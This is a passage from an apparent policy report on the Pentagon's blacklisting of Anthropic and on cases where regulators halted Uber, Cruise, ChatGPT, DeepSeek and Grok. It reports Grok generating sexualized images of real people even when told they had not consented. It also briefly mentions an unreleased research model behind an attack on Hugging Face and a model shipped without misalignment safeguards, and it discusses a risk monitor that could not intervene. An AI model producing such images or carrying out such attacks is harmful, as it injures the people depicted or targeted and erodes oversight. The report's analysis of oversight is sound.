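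Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the other case, and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the ruling that allows this does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

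### Claude's continued use in the military

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the military was still relying on Claude as it bombed Iran.

The court rulings neither caused nor prevented the Pentagon's continued use of Claude. Lin's March order expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude or change suppliers. The designation that the D.C. Circuit left in force was meant to remove Claude, but the department had given itself six months to do so.

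The Pentagon then missed its own deadline. On September 11, DefenseScoop reported that the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC later reported, citing former defense officials, contractors and others familiar with the matter, that weeks after the deadline the military was still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran (carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). In October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. A spokesperson told MeriTalk the same (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

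Much of this use happened through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the data company Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a summary of the BBC's reporting, describes how the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools can be complicated to remove once they are part of a larger system.

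### Whose rules applied

Anthropic's rules still formally applied because the contractors whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to its usage policy. Lin found that the policy for military work had contained the two limits "at all times". The department canceled its own contracts with Anthropic after the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but it could still access Claude through Maven.

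In practice, the Pentagon decided how to use Claude. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. Anthropic could still influence how a model behaved by training it before delivery, a power that worried the D.C. Circuit. The company could also decline to supply the next version, although Trump had threatened it with prosecution if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

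The evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage an operation therefore also showed that it could not tell whether the military was respecting the company's limits. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, its own staff and perhaps the contractors running the platforms would have been best placed to know. The public depended on unnamed sources talking to reporters.

An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation overseas. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question in his risk assessment as a further sign of hostility.

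### The school strike in Minab

The deadliest incident reporters have linked to Maven shows how little Anthropic knew. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

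Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His statement fits Lin's finding that the company could not see how the military used its models.

Even if Claude helped select the school, the Pentagon may have complied with Anthropic's terms. The policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but not analysis that a person reviews before ordering a strike. How much protection this gives depends on how good the review is. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. An outsider would need the strike's records to tell whether someone checked any work Claude did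 or simply approved it.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials and the commanders who answer to them should govern the use of force, including whether to go ahead with a lawful use of AI. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. The Pentagon also argues that officials and commanders need to know before an operation that their software will do what they ask.

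As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said to him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer responding to an attack might not have time to call. The government also feared that Anthropic would add more limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, as warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Watchdogs similarly complain that the companies that write safety frameworks also get to interpret them.

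Anthropic replies that a supplier need not sell its product for every lawful purpose, especially one at which it expects the product to fail. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but said his two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). "Lawful" may also be a weak standard for secret work, because the executive branch often interprets the law alone before it acts, and a court may never learn of the work. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

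These positions conflict less than the language used in February suggests. Either the government or a supplier may refuse the other's terms. Even Thayer (2026), who defends the Pentagon in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest for the period between a developer's refusal and its product's replacement, when the military still depends on the product. Leaving Claude took the Pentagon about seven months in wartime. That is a reason to settle the terms before building a model into a system like Maven, or to have a second supplier ready, but it does not justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated customers. The government's lawyers soon stopped defending that part of Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department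 of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told Lin's court that contractors could go on using Claude for work outside the department.

### What rivals agreed to

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says its contract allows use for all lawful purposes and also restricts domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but mainly by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. It says it also keeps its own technical safeguards on the models it supplies.

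OpenAI could argue that this protects the public better than Anthropic's terms did, because a developer that runs its own safeguards does not have to rely on a customer's promise. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". The underlying difference is over who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI's contract largely leaves the limits to the law.

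Google and xAI have also signed contracts with the Pentagon. If the department followed Hegseth's January memorandum, those contracts contain the "any lawful use" clause too. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

The rivals' agreements gradually weakened Anthropic's position. Anthropic had been the first developer of advanced AI to put its tools into classified government work, so at first the Pentagon could not replace it quickly. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Once those models could do the work, the Pentagon had little reason to compromise. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being available for every lawful use, but the Pentagon could still seek the same uses from another developer.

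The contract was a small loss, since its maximum value of $200 million was about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a much greater threat, which makes the refusal a costly signal. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

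Anthropic regained some bargaining power by building a model the government wanted. It briefed officials on Claude Mythos before announcing it in April, and news reports that month indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. One BBC source said that Pentagon staff used Claude tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. Trump met Amodei twice at the White House the week before the department confirmed that it had stopped using Claude.

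## Cases in which authorities stopped deployment: driverless cars, chatbots and image tools

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, although it had ordered the removal itself. Other authorities have halted AI systems within days, against the wishes of the companies that ran them. It helped that they could withdraw a permit, identify a harm, and control who could reach the system. The table covers five halts and one case in which the threat of a halt was enough.

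| Case | Rule | Breach or dispute | Time to halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, San Francisco, 2016 | Permit to test self-driving cars | Uber said its cars needed no permit | 7 days after launch | Uber moved the cars to Arizona and got a California permit in 2017 |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Permit rules on safety and honest reporting | Cruise left part of a crash out of its account | 11 days after the regulator received the full video | Cruise never regained its driverless permits |
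| Tesla, California, 2025–26 | Ban on misleading marketing | Tesla called its driver assistance "Autopilot" | No halt | Tesla changed its marketing and sued to overturn the ruling |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | A data leak, and doubts about the legal basis for training | 10 days after the leak | Service returned after four weeks; a court annulled a later fine |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law | The companies denied that EU law applied to them | 2 days after the regulator's first questions | The app left the stores, but the website still worked |
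| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | National laws on online content | Sexualized images of real people | 5 days after Britain's regulator first contacted X | Access returned after the company made promises |

### Uber's open refusal

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. The permit cost $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*.

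Uber argued that the rule did not apply. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars still needed a person to do both. The company compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, which needed no permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replied that twenty other companies had obtained permits to test similar technology and that Uber had to do the same.

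Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that the California DMV told Uber to stop on the day it launched its self-driving cars in San Francisco. Uber carried on despite a warning of legal action. ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016) reported that Uber's engineers were still working on a problem with right turns across bike lanes, where the employee in the car had to take over.

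A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 Uber cars. According to Thanawala (2016), in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, officials had determined that the state issued the registrations improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles. The cars could not legally be on the road without registrations, so the DMV could stop them without winning the argument over what "autonomous" meant. Uber withdrew them the same day. CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016) reported that the department invited the company to apply for a permit.

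Uber and OpenAI, in its dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, each argued that the disputed rule did not cover its product. Uber's cars were on the road for only seven days, whereas OpenAI's model stayed on sale while the argument continued.

California's halt kept Uber's self-driving cars off the state's roads for a few months, but it could not stop the company from moving them to Arizona, which had looser rules. In March 2017, Uber obtained the California permit it had said it did not need. A year later, one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

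### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had the permits that Uber refused to seek. In August 2023 California allowed it to run driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. Within weeks the state DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet there after two incidents, including a collision with a fire truck, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*.

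On the evening of October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and the company did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect.

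Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. A law firm that the company hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to play all of it in their meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm also found that the employees knew about the dragging but relied on the video to reveal it instead of telling officials.

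The DMV gave two main grounds for suspending commercial service. The taxi's second movement suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California's rules made misrepresentation alone a ground for suspension. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but a request would not delay the suspension, and police could impound any car that kept operating.

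Cruise paused its driverless cars in San Francisco that day. The suspension had no end date, and the DMV would reinstate the permits only once Cruise met the department's requirements. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

### Open and hidden non-compliance

Uber and Cruise were both off the road within about three weeks of the events that led to their removal, but Cruise faced much more serious consequences. Uber paid no fine for its week without a permit and could return by filling in a form. Cruise paid a total of about $2.1 million: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. Its chief executive resigned and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors,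 which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise's robotaxis, stopped funding them in December 2024.

Concealment does not explain the whole difference. Cruise's car had seriously injured someone, while Uber's had injured nobody in San Francisco. General Motors also had commercial reasons to stop, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition. But the collision began with another driver, and the criminal fine was for the false report rather than the crash. Cruise might have kept its permits if on October 3 it had described the dragging.

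The fines were tiny compared with what General Motors had invested in Cruise. Most of Cruise's loss came from being unable to operate, a penalty that regulators of language models cannot easily impose. Waymo's driverless taxis stayed on the same streets, so the DMV could punish Cruise without depriving the city of the technology.

### Tesla and the threat of a suspension

California's case against Tesla, like the state's later lawsuit against OpenAI, concerned the company's statements. In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for systems that need a driver's constant attention. More than three years later, the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing broke the law, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had written that the name "Autopilot" belonged to a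 tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. But the DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

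Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and had already added wording to "Full Self-Driving" to show that a driver must supervise. On February 17, 2026, 63 days after the decision, the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that the company would keep its licenses. Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* (2026) reported that Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling, so the finding may not stand.

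Tesla never had to stop selling cars, but it changed wording it had defended for years once the suspension had a date. A regulator that issues licenses can influence a company in this way even if it never carries out the threat. But the case was slow, and Tesla sold cars under the disputed names throughout it.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy used data protection law against ChatGPT because no authority had licensed the chatbot. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

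OpenAI itself closed ChatGPT to users in Italy, since it could hardly run the service there without processing their data. The Garante's order did not require internet providers to block it. The Garante suspended the ban on April 11 and ordered several changes, and OpenAI restored access on April 28. By then it had added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training and an age check for new users. ChatGPT had been unavailable to ordinary users in Italy for four weeks, though some Italians kept using it through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

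The Garante had less success with the €15 million fine it imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. Its findings, as the Tribunale di Roma (2026) listed them, included that OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Garante, had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models, and had no system to verify users' ages. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not carried out the public information campaign it had ordered when it suspended the ban. In the regulator's view, OpenAI had therefore regained access to the market without meeting one of the terms.

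The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. EU rules assign cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its penalty proceedings.

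The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date and had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for the distinction and said the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

The ban took 10 days, while the fine took 19 months and was overturned. A company can lawfully move its European base during an investigation, and the regulator then loses the case. But the judge noted that EU law still lets each national authority take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection, so moving protects a company less from a ban than from a fine.

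### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days of its release. On January 28, 2025, it sent questions to the two companies behind the service. On January 30 it received their answer, which said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante judged the answer entirely insufficient and ordered the companies that same day to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

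This time the service stayed reachable, even though the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported that people who had already installed the app could still use it, and that the service also worked through the website. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* also found the website accessible, although DeepSeek was limiting new sign-ups because of cyberattacks.

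The Garante's order against DeepSeek was much the same as its 2023 order against OpenAI. Both relied on the company to carry them out. OpenAI did so because it had a business to protect in Europe and wanted to reach an agreement. DeepSeek's companies disputed that the Garante had any authority over them, which made the order weak. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so people could run the model on their own computers or use it through other firms, and no order to DeepSeek could have recalled those copies.

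### Grok's sexualized images

xAI made image generation and editing in its chatbot, Grok, available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's later lawsuit. People on X, Elon Musk's social network, then asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a research group, examined posts from the last week of the year and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a sample.

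Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to act, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Malaysia's regulator had first asked X for safeguards. Marketing-Interactive (2026) reported that X's replies of January 7 and 9 relied on users to report abuse, and that the regulator complained the replies did not address risks in the tool's design.

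xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers. In mid-January it also said it had introduced measures to refuse requests for sexualized images of real people, such as edits that put them in swimwear, and to block such requests wherever the images were illegal. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, called the changes welcome but kept its investigation open. Its caution was reasonable. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images even after users told it that the people shown had not consented, as CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* recalled.

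Governments lifted their blocks on Grok after receiving promises from X and xAI. Malaysia restored access after X offered "additional preventive and security measures", according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Indonesia followed in February, at least three weeks after its block began, and warned that it could suspend Grok again if it found violations. xAI promised the Philippines a version with no pornographic content. These promises are safety commitments like those companies made in Washington and Seoul, but the governments receiving them had just shown they would cut off the service.

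### The investigations that continued

Britain and the EU investigated X but did not block Grok. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on January 12 and can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. X's January changes therefore made a block harder to justify, even if the company had broken the law before making them.

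Ofcom had issued no provisional finding by October 14. That day it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X had closed gaps in its age checks for pornography.

Ofcom had less power over Grok's separate app and website, where it could not investigate the creation of illegal images because Britain's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. The company still restricted images of real people in revealing clothes, and later stopped British users from generating pornographic images, after what Ofcom described as engagement with the regulator. The episode shows that a regulator can sometimes get a safeguard it has no clear power to order, although the threat of new legislation or of penalties against X may have helped.

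In late January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not decided the case by December 3. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports had to cover Grok, either as part of X or as a related system, although X could argue that a chatbot is a separate service from a social network. Vergnolle's argument is based on the companies' legal structure and the technical links between the products.

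On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs Grok, under their consumer protection laws over sexualized images. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceXSI replied that such images have no place on X or in Grok, that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways around them, and that it reports offenders to the police. The lawsuits had only just begun, and California was still conducting its own investigation in February.

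The EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban took effect in early December. The Commission immediately asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Being questioned does not mean that the companies did anything wrong. The Commission asked them because many people find the tools through app stores, search and social media, and because a regulator can reach these companies even when a tool's maker ignores it.

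### Whether the conditions hold for frontier language models

A permit requirement can partly make up for the lack of an identifiable harm, and vice versa. The DMV stopped Uber without showing that its cars had hurt anyone, because the company lacked the required permit. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia had no permit to withdraw, but they could point to leaked data or humiliating images of real people. Neither a permit requirement nor an identifiable harm makes up for a lack of control over access, as the Garante's DeepSeek case showed.

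Frontier language models do not need such a permit, so regulators have none to withdraw. If a permit were required, a regulator could keep a product off the market until the developer satisfied the regulator, as the DMV did with Cruise, without having to persuade a judge first. A permit can also make honesty a condition of operating. If Cruise's rules applied to AI developers, a company that left a dangerous event out of a report could lose permission to offer its product, not only face a fine under SB 53.

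The argument against such permits is that a regulator would have to know what to require. The DMV could see on video that a taxi had dragged someone, but developers and their critics cannot agree on how to measure whether a model is autonomous. A mistaken halt would also be expensive. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would take in about $3 billion in that time, and a halt would cause its customers to lose work as well. But Uber's 16 cars failed a requirement that was easy to check, and a permit could still include others of that kind, such as a published risk assessment or access for outside evaluators.

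Waiting for identifiable harm before halting deployment works poorly for the dangers that safety frameworks address. Nobody could name a victim of GPT-5.3-Codex's missing misalignment safeguards or of Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm would become obvious too late for a halt to prevent it. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim, but taking ChatGPT offline would not have stopped the unreleased research model responsible for most of it.

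A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close it to a whole country overnight, as OpenAI did in Italy, which is easier than removing cars from the streets. Withdrawing access is harder when customers have built the model into their own systems, as the Pentagon had with Claude, and impossible once the developer has published the weights. A national block also does not stop the developer from using the model internally, which is much harder to detect than a driverless taxi.

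Authorities have had more success with narrower halts. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits but let it keep testing with a person at the wheel, and xAI could restrict one kind of image without withdrawing Grok. A regulator could order a developer to switch off a model's most advanced hacking abilities, or its ability to act unsupervised, while leaving the rest of the product available. Such an order would disrupt users less and be easier to defend in court. OpenAI already limits Astra's hacking abilities to selected testers, so it has the technical means to comply. For models still in training or internal use, however, a regulator would need inspectors inside the company to know whether it had complied.
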